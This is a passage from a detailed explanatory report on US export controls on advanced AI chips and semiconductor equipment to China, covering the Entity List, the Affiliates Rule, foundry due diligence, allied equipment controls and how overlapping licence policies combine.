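A listed company can petition the chair in writing for removal, giving reasons and evidence. BIS estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours. The company's best argument is usually that it has stopped the conduct that got it listed and is unlikely to resume it, because that is the regulation's test for removal. All four departments must agree to remove the company. The departments can appeal the result, but the company has no further appeal within the Commerce Department.

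### What a listing changes

Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will review applications. The entries for Megaspeed and the six other companies cover all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. An American supplier would need a licence even to send Megaspeed EAR99 goods, such as network cables, and BIS would probably refuse it. Licence exceptions are not available unless the entry allows them.

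The licence requirement applies if the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee or the end user. It therefore applies even if the listed company only assembles servers for an unlisted customer.

A listing restricts what a company can receive from suppliers. It does not restrict what the company sells, freeze its assets or stop Americans from using its products. It also does not affect published software and model weights, so Zhipu can still download open-weight American models, and Americans can download Zhipu's.

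### Footnotes 1, 4 and 5

An ordinary listing does not cover foreign-made goods that fall outside the EAR. For example, a Taiwanese company could sell a listed Chinese buyer a simple controller chip with no American content. BIS therefore marks some entries with footnotes. Each footnote applies an extra foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods produced using specified US technology, software or equipment.

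| Footnote | Main targets | Foreign-made goods covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huawei and its affiliates | Any type of product made with the specified US inputs |
| 4 | Supercomputing and advanced-chip companies | Any type of product made with a slightly longer list of US inputs |
| 5 | Companies involved in advanced chipmaking | Specified chipmaking equipment |

BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, but Huawei could still have foreign factories make chips it had designed. BIS dates the licence requirement in footnote 1 to August 2020. It applies if the supplier knows that Huawei is a party to the sale, or that the product will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders. A chip factory therefore can't avoid the rule by delivering to a contract manufacturer that builds Huawei's servers. However, licence exceptions remain available for these foreign-made goods, and BIS reviews applications case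 by case if the goods can support telecoms equipment below the 5G level.

Footnote 4 works in almost the same way, except that its list of US inputs also includes encryption software and technology, and it has no general allowance for licence exceptions.

TSMC may make a weak chip on an older process, such as 28 or 40 nanometres, for an unlisted designer in Shanghai without a licence. If the designer has a footnote 4 entry, TSMC needs a licence for any chip from a factory that uses the specified US equipment, however weak the chip or old the process.

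The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created footnote 5 in December 2024. A foreign-made machine of a specified type can meet the footnote's test just by containing a chip from a factory that uses US-derived equipment, and nearly all modern machines contain such chips. Whether the supplier needs a licence also depends on where it is headquartered and where it ships from. By April 2026 BIS had extended the rule to factories in China that produce advanced chips, even if they are not on the Entity List.

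### AI companies on the list

BIS added Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, to the Entity List in March 2023 for acquiring American goods in support of China's military modernisation. In October 2023 it added the GPU designers Biren and Moore Threads, each with a footnote 4 designation. BIS said it listed them because they work on advanced computing chips, which could provide AI for weapons and surveillance.

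BIS added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. In March 2025 BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, for developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. On the same day it listed six Inspur subsidiaries for contributing to supercomputers for the Chinese military.

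BIS's reasons for listing changed over these two years. It accused Inspur Group of buying American goods for a military purpose, but it listed Zhipu and the Beijing Academy for their research. The legal standard allows this because the conduct only has to be contrary to US interests. BIS normally publishes only a sentence or two of reasons, so outsiders have little evidence to test a claim that an institute's models serve the military.

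Advanced chips going to China already need a licence whoever the buyer is, so being added to the Entity List mainly affects a Chinese AI developer's purchases of ordinary equipment and weaker chips, and its access to the more lenient review of H200s. Zhipu continued to release new models after it was listed in January 2025.

### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

BIS listed the six subsidiaries two years after it listed Inspur Group. During those two years, an American supplier could treat a separately incorporated Inspur company as unlisted, because BIS applied a "legally distinct" standard. Under that standard, a listing covered the listed company's branch offices but not subsidiaries with their own legal identity.

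Under this standard, BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025), a listed company could form a new company and keep buying until BIS found it and published another rule. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extended listings to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. BIS took the threshold from Treasury's sanctions rules, which many exporters already followed.

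BIS gives an example with four companies:

1. Company A is on the list. Its entry covers all items, with a presumption of denial.
2. Company B is on the list with milder terms: only items on the control list need a licence, and BIS reviews applications case by case.
3. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule covers C. The stricter terms apply, which are A's.
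4. C owns 50 percent of Company D, so the rule covers D as well, also on A's terms.

The rule treats C as if it were on the list, so it also covers D, even though A and B have a combined economic interest of only 25 percent in D (0.5 × 0.5). If B sold one percentage point of its stake in C, their combined stake in C would fall to 49 percent and the rule would cover neither C nor D. BIS still advises sellers to be careful in such cases, since a large minority stake is a warning sign of diversion.

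The rule made screening harder for exporters, who could no longer rely on checking names against a published list and had to find out who owned their customers. If an exporter knew that a listed company had a stake in a customer but did not know how large it was, it had to find out, identify a licence exception that applied or apply for a licence. An exporter that got the ownership wrong could be liable even if it had acted in good faith.

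In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), BIS estimated that suspending the affiliates rule would reduce licence applications by 245 over the year, less than 1 percent of the number it processes. The estimate leaves out sales that companies would abandon without applying.

The ownership rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. It was due to return automatically when the year ended, but on 9 November 2026 BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return to 10 January 2027. The online edition of the regulations still included the rule in July 2026, so a reader who missed the suspension notice could mistake it for current law.

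BIS gave no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects it with the trade truce between the two countries. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports that China at the same time extended its own suspension of measures against 11 American companies, for two months from 10 November, to carry out what negotiators had agreed in September. The matching periods suggest an exchange, and whether the rule returns in January probably depends on the next round of talks.

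The suspension has less effect on advanced chips than on other goods. The headquarters test already requires a licence to ship an H200 to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, whether or not anyone in the group is on the list. EAR99 goods are not subject to that test, and an unlisted subsidiary can usually buy them without a licence. The suspension could also matter for H200 sales inside China. The January 2026 rule excludes parties on the Entity List, but a listed company's separate subsidiary does not count as listed while the suspension lasts. Officials could still refuse a licence because of the parent.

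In the meantime, BIS has two slower tools. It can send a seller an "is informed" letter about a customer that acts as a front for a listed company, or it can list affiliates one by one. In November 2026, it made separate entries under Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for companies with Megaspeed in their names.

### Listings that BIS held back

BIS added 463 entries to the list in 2022 and 465 in 2023, according to Elizabeth Warren's July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee. It added 29 in October 2025, 19 of them under China (BIS, 2025). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the July 2026 hearing that BIS had listed no Chinese company since then, the longest such gap in more than a decade.

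The gap was at least partly deliberate, according to Reuters. In June 2026 two people familiar with the matter told the news agency that the Commerce Department had held off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as national security risks because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The companies included DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight AI models, and ChangXin Memory Technologies, a maker of memory chips.

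It is less clear who made the decision and how far the listings had got. A company can be flagged as a risk before the committee has voted on it. Warren's letter cites reports that BIS refused to add the companies, and another report that the administration stopped BIS from adding them. Warren also asked whether the committee was still meeting regularly. Formally, State, Defense and Energy could outvote Commerce and list DeepSeek, but Commerce controls when a proposal reaches the committee, and the President makes the final decision on an appeal.

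The delay helps DeepSeek. While it stays off the list, a seller can apply to supply it with H200s under case-by-case review, and a Chinese cloud company with licensed H200s can accept it as a customer. A listing would end both options. For ChangXin, the main risk of a listing is losing its supply of machines and spare parts. A company that learns it may be listed also has time to stock up on goods it can still buy without a licence.

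Meeks accused President Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" in negotiations with China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered that it was important to enforce the restrictions on companies already on the list. That is a reasonable priority for an agency with few staff, but it doesn't explain why BIS would hold back names that officials had already examined. A better defence of waiting during negotiations is that a listing is hard to undo, because any one department can block a removal.

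The November 2026 additions only partly ended the pause. All seven companies are in Southeast Asia, and the additions don't include DeepSeek or ChangXin. Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, but the BIS listing applies to every other supplier too, and it covers spare parts and unpublished software as well as chips.

### Military buyers and the Pentagon's list

Several other restrictions apply to buyers with military links or to buyers that US officials cannot check. They are easy to confuse with the Entity List, but they have different effects:

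| Restriction | Who it covers in China | What a seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Military end-use and end-user rule (BIS) | Armed forces, national police, most government intelligence bodies and those who support military production or maintenance | Get a licence for items on a special list |
| Military-intelligence rule (BIS) | Intelligence and reconnaissance bodies of the armed forces | Get a licence for any item subject to the EAR |
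| Unverified List (BIS) | Companies whose reliability US officials could not confirm | Get a signed statement from the buyer if the sale needs no licence |
| Chinese military companies list (Pentagon) | Companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military or its industrial base | Nothing under the export rules |

The first two rules depend on what the seller knows. BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but its coverage of buyers inside China is incomplete, so a seller must also consider whether an unlisted customer meets the definition. A company meets it if its "actions or functions are intended to support" a military end use. Military end use covers building goods into military items, or using goods to help develop, produce, operate or repair those items. A Chinese company that makes guidance systems for missiles is therefore a military end user even if BIS has never listed it.

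This rule requires a licence only for items on the special list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744* confirms that the same limit applies to companies on the Military End-User List. But if a sale needs a licence for any reason, BIS applies a presumption of denial when the goods are for a Chinese military end user. BIS would apply that presumption to an H200 for such a buyer even though the chip's performance is below the January 2026 limits.

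The Unverified List covers companies on which officials could not complete a check, for example because they could not find the company or its government did not cooperate. A listed buyer must promise in the signed statement to cooperate with future checks. If its government keeps blocking checks, the committee can move the company to the Entity List.

The Pentagon's list comes from a separate statute, section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. It covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, and "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industrial base. A company can belong to the second group because of ties to government research and industrial programmes, even if it makes no weapons. The main legal consequence is that, since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not contract directly with companies on the list.

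The list still strains relations with China. On 22 June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the ban a response to the Pentagon's latest additions to the list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026).

The Pentagon and BIS apply different legal tests, so the Pentagon can name Alibaba or Tencent without making either a military end user under BIS's rules. A cloud company that takes part in a state technology programme might meet the Pentagon's definition but not BIS's. The Pentagon's finding is still a reason for a seller to look more closely, because BIS can infer that a seller knew the facts if it chose not to ask about them.

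The Defense Department had named Tencent in January 2025 and also reviews licence applications, so officials knew of that finding when they considered the company's purchases. The approvals were therefore not simply a case of one department licensing what another had condemned. Defense either did not object to the sales or objected and did not prevail, and the approval figures do not show which.

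## Chipmaking equipment and foreign chip factories

A Chinese company that can't get an H200 can order Huawei's Ascend 910C without any US official seeing the order. BIS therefore tries to limit the supply of such chips by restricting which machines chip factories in China can buy and what factories elsewhere, above all TSMC's, may make for Chinese designers.

### The machines and their codes

A factory builds a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, repeating a few types of steps hundreds of times.

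| Machine | What it does | Main codes |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light | 3B001.f, 3B993.f |
| Etching | Cuts the pattern into the layer by removing material | 3B001.c |
| Deposition | Adds thin films of metal, insulator or semiconductor | 3B001.d |
| Inspection and testing | Finds defects and checks the circuits | 3B002 |

In December 2024, BIS created 3B993 and 3B994, which cover additional chipmaking equipment and components and accessories specially designed for it. A seller needs a licence to ship a machine in 3B001 or 3B002 to China. For 3B993 and 3B994, whether a seller needs a licence depends mainly on which factory or buyer will receive the machine.

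Lithography limits how small a circuit can be. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories use the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a much longer wavelength. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Factories can still make very small features with them by exposing the same layer several times, though the extra steps raise costs and spoil more chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has made Huawei's recent processors this way.

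Repeated exposures only work if each one lines up with the last, so the alignment error, or "overlay", determines which of the two lithography codes applies. An immersion machine with an error of 1.50 nanometres or less falls under 3B001, and one with an error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 under 3B993. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on equipment, software and know-how that improve the resolution or overlay of DUV machines. Without these controls, a factory could have bought a less precise machine and then a kit to upgrade it.

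### Which factories count as advanced

Many of the rules apply only to factories that produce "advanced-node" chips. The EAR define these by type:

- **Logic chips**, which include processors, are advanced if the factory makes them at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors.
- **NAND chips**, which store data when the power is off, are advanced if they have 128 or more layers of memory cells.
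- **DRAM chips** are advanced if the memory cell is smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, if they hold more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if a die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias.

Through-silicon vias are vertical connections through the chip that HBM makers need to join the stacked dies. Because the definition includes these vias, the factory controls cover HBM production, separately from the control on finished HBM.

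BIS revised its DRAM definition twice. In 2022 it used an industry label, "18 nm half-pitch". In December 2024 it replaced the label with measurements from an industry roadmap, a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres and a density above 0.288 gigabits. It then found that the roadmap described a theoretical chip and that actual products of that generation fell outside the limits. Six weeks later it widened both limits, which brought in DRAM plants that the December definition had missed. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's main DRAM maker, isn't on the Entity List, so whether its suppliers need licences depends largely on this definition.

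### Section 744.23

The main control on supplying these factories is section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. A supplier needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, if the supplier knows the item will be used to develop or produce chips at a facility in China that makes advanced-node chips. An American company can sell ordinary water pumps to a factory making 28-nanometre chips without a licence under this section, but needs one to sell the same pumps to a factory making 7-nanometre chips.

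A supplier that doesn't know how advanced the factory is needs a licence only for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the electronics part of the control list. In that case, the pump company may sell without a licence, but the maker of an etching machine still needs one. This division is sensible because a toolmaker normally has to learn a good deal about a production line to install its machine there. As elsewhere in the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable.

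Chipmakers have a reason to understate how advanced their factories are. BIS added eight warning signs for exporters in the December 2024 rules, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. One concerns a building physically connected to an advanced factory, for example by a bridge that carries wafers between the two.

The section also requires a licence for chip design software if the supplier knows it will be used to design an advanced-node chip for production in China. Assembly, testing and packaging do not count as production unless they change the chip's technology level. These factory provisions do not apply to factories with a footnote 5 entry on the Entity List, because their entries impose separate requirements. Squire Patton Boggs describe a licence exception for some less advanced factories that permits limited exports under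 strict conditions.

Section 744.23 requires a licence for anything on the control list that is going to China for the development or production of chipmaking equipment or its components. If BIS controlled only finished machines, a Chinese toolmaker could import the lenses, valves and lasers and build the machines itself. The rule also covers indirect routes. Suppose an American company sells a listed laser to a firm in Malaysia, which builds it into an etching machine for a toolmaker headquartered in Beijing. The laser needs a licence if the Beijing company is developing or producing the machine, even if the work happens outside China. A separate general licence lets American and allied toolmakers continue to have some less restricted parts made in China.

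### Who gets a licence

The review policy depends on who owns the factory. Applications face a presumption of denial if the factory's owner is headquartered in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent. They get a *presumption of approval* if the factory belongs to a company from the United States or from one of two groups of mostly allied and partner countries, and a Chinese company doesn't own the majority. Officials then grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Most other cases get case-by-case review.

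As an exception to the presumption of denial, BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made product does the same job and does not need a licence under the section. An American toolmaker can therefore argue that a refusal would only send the order to a Japanese rival. How widely this exception applies depends on how closely allied governments follow US policy. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule includes no changes to these provisions on factories.

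### Machines made outside the United States

American toolmakers build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia, and several of their main rivals are Japanese or Dutch. BIS controls foreign-made machines through the equipment foreign direct product rule, which it added in December 2024. The rule covers the more sensitive machines in 3B001 and some in 3B002 if they are going to China and were made with specified US technology, software or equipment. A chip inside the machine can be enough to bring it under the rule, as under footnote 5.

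Read literally, this covers almost every advanced machine in the world, but BIS exempts shipments from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, and leaves those governments to apply their own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not exempt. A Korean company needs a US licence to ship a covered etching machine from Seoul to Shanghai, while ASML ships from the Netherlands under Dutch law.

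The parallel rule for footnote 5 companies covers a wider range of machines. In January 2025, BIS extended it to unlisted advanced logic and DRAM plants, but not to NAND plants. The exemption for allied countries also applies to this rule, but a toolmaker headquartered in China can't obtain it by shipping from Germany.

### American engineers

Chipmaking machines need constant adjustment, spare parts and software updates, so a factory can lose much of its output if the toolmaker's engineers stop coming. Under section 744.6, a US person needs a licence to ship, service or help supply items for an advanced-node factory in China, even if those items are not subject to the EAR. BIS introduced this requirement in October 2022. Within days, the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory, a Chinese NAND producer.

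The limit exempts individuals employed by American and many allied companies. An American engineer employed by ASML can service a machine in Shanghai if Dutch rules permit it, but an American who works for a Chinese toolmaker needs a licence to do the equivalent job. The limit therefore applies mostly to American companies and to Americans who work for Chinese companies.

### Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

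Samsung makes NAND chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. Until the end of 2025, all three companies were "validated end-users" at these plants. BIS had vetted the plants in advance, so suppliers could ship American equipment to them without applying for a licence each time.

BIS began to shrink the programme in December 2024, when it removed three participants (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). In August 2025 it withdrew the status of the Samsung and SK Hynix plants, and Fortune (2025) reported soon afterwards that TSMC's Nanjing site would lose it too. BIS expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result.

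Annual licences have since avoided most of that paperwork. The Standard's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reports that the two Korean companies received approval for all of 2026. TSMC also received an annual licence for Nanjing, and said in a statement quoted by Cao (2025), in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*, that individual suppliers do not need their own. In daily operation this is close to the old arrangement, but the licences expire every December and chipmakers plan their equipment purchases years ahead.

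It is unclear how far Samsung and SK Hynix may upgrade their Chinese plants. When BIS withdrew the standing permissions, it said it intended to grant licences for running existing factories but not for adding capacity or improving technology. That is stricter than the presumption of approval in section 744.23. Yet both companies are modernising the plants to make more advanced memory chips, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), which cites Reuters. Samsung says it is working closely with Washington on the changes. Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026) forecasts higher equipment spending at the NAND plants through 2027. BIS may have relaxed its position, or it may not regard replacing machines on an existing line as a forbidden upgrade. The companies may also be buying more equipment from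 outside the United States.

The case for annual review is that a memory plant in China trains Chinese engineers and could fall under Chinese control in a crisis. But annual review burdens companies from allied countries that also invest in America. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (November 2026) linked the restrictions to doubts about two NAND factories in New York, on which SK Hynix's US subsidiary planned to spend about $45 billion.

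### The Netherlands, Japan and the MATCH Act

The Dutch government has required licences for ASML's better immersion machines since September 2023, and a year later it extended the requirement to two older models. Japan has controlled 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. These controls match the American ones fairly well for the most advanced machines but are narrower for ordinary equipment, because neither country has a rule as broad as section 744.23, which can cover even a pump. The April 2026 letters on sales to Hua Hong, the clearest new American restriction of the year, did not bind foreign toolmakers.

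The proposed Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable limits on selling and servicing equipment, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to equipment from allies that had not, and those allies would in effect lose their present exemption. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) identifies the targets as immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already delivered to China.

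The part on support could have the quicker effect, because Chinese factories already own many immersion machines and a ban on new sales would not reduce their output. Without spare parts, a machine gradually becomes less accurate and spends more time idle.

The MATCH Act gained momentum when its supporters attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three China-focused export control measures to that bill. In late November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the link had made the Act much more likely to pass, and that removing it was the Dutch government's main priority. The Act had not become law by early December.

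European governments object more to the bill's method than to its aim. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called it "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Germany has its own stake because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said that European controls were effective and there was "no leakage".

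That claim is true only if "leakage" means sales that break European rules, whereas the bill's American supporters are worried about sales that those rules allow. They have a fair point that a US ban achieves little when a Dutch or Japanese machine can replace the American one. But the United States gets much of its information about machines in China from allied companies and governments, and needs their cooperation to enforce any rule on engineers and spare parts. A law that overrides their decisions puts both at risk.

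### The dies that reached Huawei

Equipment controls don't stop a Chinese company from having its chips made in Taiwan. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC would have needed a US licence to make it for Huawei. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered a matching die from TSMC. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but TSMC stopped supplying it, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

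US government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million processors, before any losses in packaging. At a TPP of 12,032 each, those processors would have the same total TPP as about 760,000 H200s.

TSMC had relied on what the customer told it about the chip. BIS had earlier advised factories to be suspicious of a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but a chip with fewer transistors can exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could also order a die that didn't look powerful and have another company package it into a more powerful product. The factory often couldn't check a chip's performance itself, because contracts may forbid it to analyse the customer's design, and a design file doesn't readily show how fast the finished chip will be.

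### The foundry presumption

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 replaced the customer's word with things a factory can measure. If a factory or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. The chip then needs a licence wherever a data-centre AI chip would. The original rule allowed three ways to rebut the presumption:

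- **A trusted designer.** BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could qualify as "authorised" if the factory reported on them to BIS every quarter.
- **Packaging by the factory.** The factory packages the chip itself outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
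- **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 listed packaging companies gives the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The factory estimates the transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a chip reaches 30 billion at 300 square millimetres, well under half the size of the H200's die. The count covers everything in the package, so two dies with 20 billion transistors each would together exceed the limit.

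Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has had to apply for approval to be authorised, and the status lasts 180 days from the application. That is a tight schedule for BIS, which has a backlog. A company that applied on 1 May would lose the status on 28 October if BIS had not approved its application by then.

Companies with a Chinese parent could never become approved or authorised designers. Before November 2026 they could still use the two packaging routes, so a Shanghai company could have TSMC make a small 7-nanometre chip for a car's entertainment system, for example. The November rule closed both routes to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China and other countries of concern (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). It also closed them to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

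For a Chinese designer, the presumption can therefore no longer be overcome, and even a small chip with no plausible use in AI needs a licence if it is made on an advanced process. This explains TSMC's reported plan to halt unlicensed orders of this kind. A Singaporean designer with no Chinese owners can still apply for approval, but the same presumption applies to its chips until it is approved.

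이 describes the rule's target as Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia that split a design into parts below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese factories. The two packaging routes had mostly served small designers without approved status, so much of the burden falls on honest start-ups in the five countries. Korean companies are also exposed, since six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean. The rule still depends on the factory identifying the designer's real owner, and a shell company in Tokyo with a well-hidden Chinese parent could pass as an ordinary Japanese customer.

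### How much China buys and makes

The controls have not stopped China from buying equipment. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on China reported that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion in 2024 on machines from the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and about 39 percent of the five companies' sales. Most of the purchases were legal. Some of the machines went to factories that make older kinds of chip, and some buyers were stocking up before the next rule. These purchases make total spending a poor measure of AI chip capacity, because older machines cannot replace an EUV machine, however many a factory buys.

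Estimates of what Chinese factories produce differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Much of the difference probably comes from how each estimate treats the TSMC dies. A processor that Huawei assembled in 2025 around a die made in Taiwan is little evidence of what SMIC can make. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for its whole Ascend range. Huawei does not publish its output or the share of dies that work.

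Memory may be the tighter limit. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so 600,000 of them would need 4.8 million stacks. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that ChangXin could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 processors. Huawei would have to get the rest from inventory bought before the December 2024 control on HBM, or through smuggling. If ChangXin learns to make HBM sooner than expected, this limit will loosen quickly, which is a strong reason to watch DRAM equipment as closely as lithography.

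Even the higher forecasts leave China far behind. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, calculated for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, but the calculation used generous assumptions about Huawei's production. All of these forecasts are at least a year old, and an unexpected improvement at SMIC would change them.

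Part of the gap would exist without controls, because Nvidia's chips improve every year and TSMC is very good at making them. The controls also give China a reason to replace foreign machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to use domestic equipment for at least half of any new capacity. The same month, it reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to make working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

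## How the controls combine in single transactions

A shipment of 1,000 H200s to Malaysia may need a licence because of the chip, the country, the buyer's parent company and the customer who will rent the machines. Each of these requirements has its own review policy, and the policies can conflict.

### The order of the questions

An exporter saves work by asking the questions in this order, because the early answers determine which of the later ones matter:

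1. Is the item subject to the EAR, and what is its classification?
2. Where does the shipment start and end? The review policy for an H200 depends on both.
3. Who are the parties, where are their ultimate parents headquartered, and is any of them on a list? This includes companies that only handle the goods on the way.
4. What will the item be used for, and who will have access to it?
5. Does a licence exception cover every requirement found so far?
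6. Which review policy goes with each remaining requirement, and what evidence must the applicant file?

An exporter that finds one licence requirement must still check for others. BIS instructs exporters to read every end-use and end-user prohibition in part 744 before deciding which ones apply. BIS can also inform a seller that a shipment already in transit needs a licence under one of these rules, and the seller may not then proceed without one.

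An official investigating an old sale also has to determine which law applied on the day of the sale. This is hardest for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries between May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and November 2026. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, determined that the announcement was a "rule" that could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expect this decision to have little practical effect because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything, but they think it added to the confusion.

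### When several review policies apply

When several review policies apply to an application, the strictest normally determines the outcome. BIS's *Part 742* provides that officials review the application under each policy, and that BIS issues a licence "only if an application can be approved under all" of them. If one policy calls for case-by-case review and another for a presumption of denial, the applicant has to overcome the presumption.

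Under the January 2026 rule, if an application meets the criteria of more than one policy, "this licensing policy and its requirements will be applied". This clause is in the paragraph of section 742.6 that covers China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Read broadly, it would replace the general rule for every H200 sold to China, and case-by-case review might then prevail even over a presumption of denial elsewhere in the EAR.

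BIS probably did not intend the clause to override policies in other parts of the regulations. If the clause did that, BIS would not have needed to amend section 744.23 separately for qualifying chips.

A narrower reading fits the text better. In June 2026, the eCFR still contained other policies for the same chips in the paragraphs next to the clause, left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. These gave a presumption of approval for exports to certain allied countries, and to most other countries up to 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. An H200 for a Chinese company's subsidiary in an allied country therefore fell under two policies, one favouring approval because of the country and the other favouring denial because of the parent. The clause settled that conflict in favour of denial.

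The November 2026 rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and amended section 742.6. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions the overlap clause, so it is uncertain whether the rule left the clause unchanged. A seller would need to check the current text before relying on the clause.

If the January policy is unchanged, as seems likely, the general rule in part 742 produces the same results for the six sales below with or without the clause. The policy gives case-by-case review to applications that meet its tests and a presumption of denial to "all other applications", so no application can fall under both.

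### Six transactions

Suppose an American server maker wants to ship 1,000 H200s from California to a cloud company in Hangzhou that is on no US list. The chip and the destination trigger the licence requirement, and BIS reviews the application case by case if the seller files the nine certifications. Section 744.24 could add a second requirement, also with case-by-case review, if the company rents enough of the chips to a Chinese developer. The company's customers are likely to be the main difficulty. BIS wants the application to stipulate that the data centre will limit how customers use the chips, for both training and running models, to prevent unauthorised access, but US officials have few ways to check that in Hangzhou.

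If the same company wants the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, a licence is required both under the headquarters test and because Malaysia is one of the five countries in the November 2026 rule. The application faces a presumption of denial regardless of laboratory tests and sales figures, because the January rule eases review only for end users located in China or Macau. BIS has been more lenient about chips already at such sites. Rosenbaum and Levitt report that its May 2026 guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, but did not define "bona fide".

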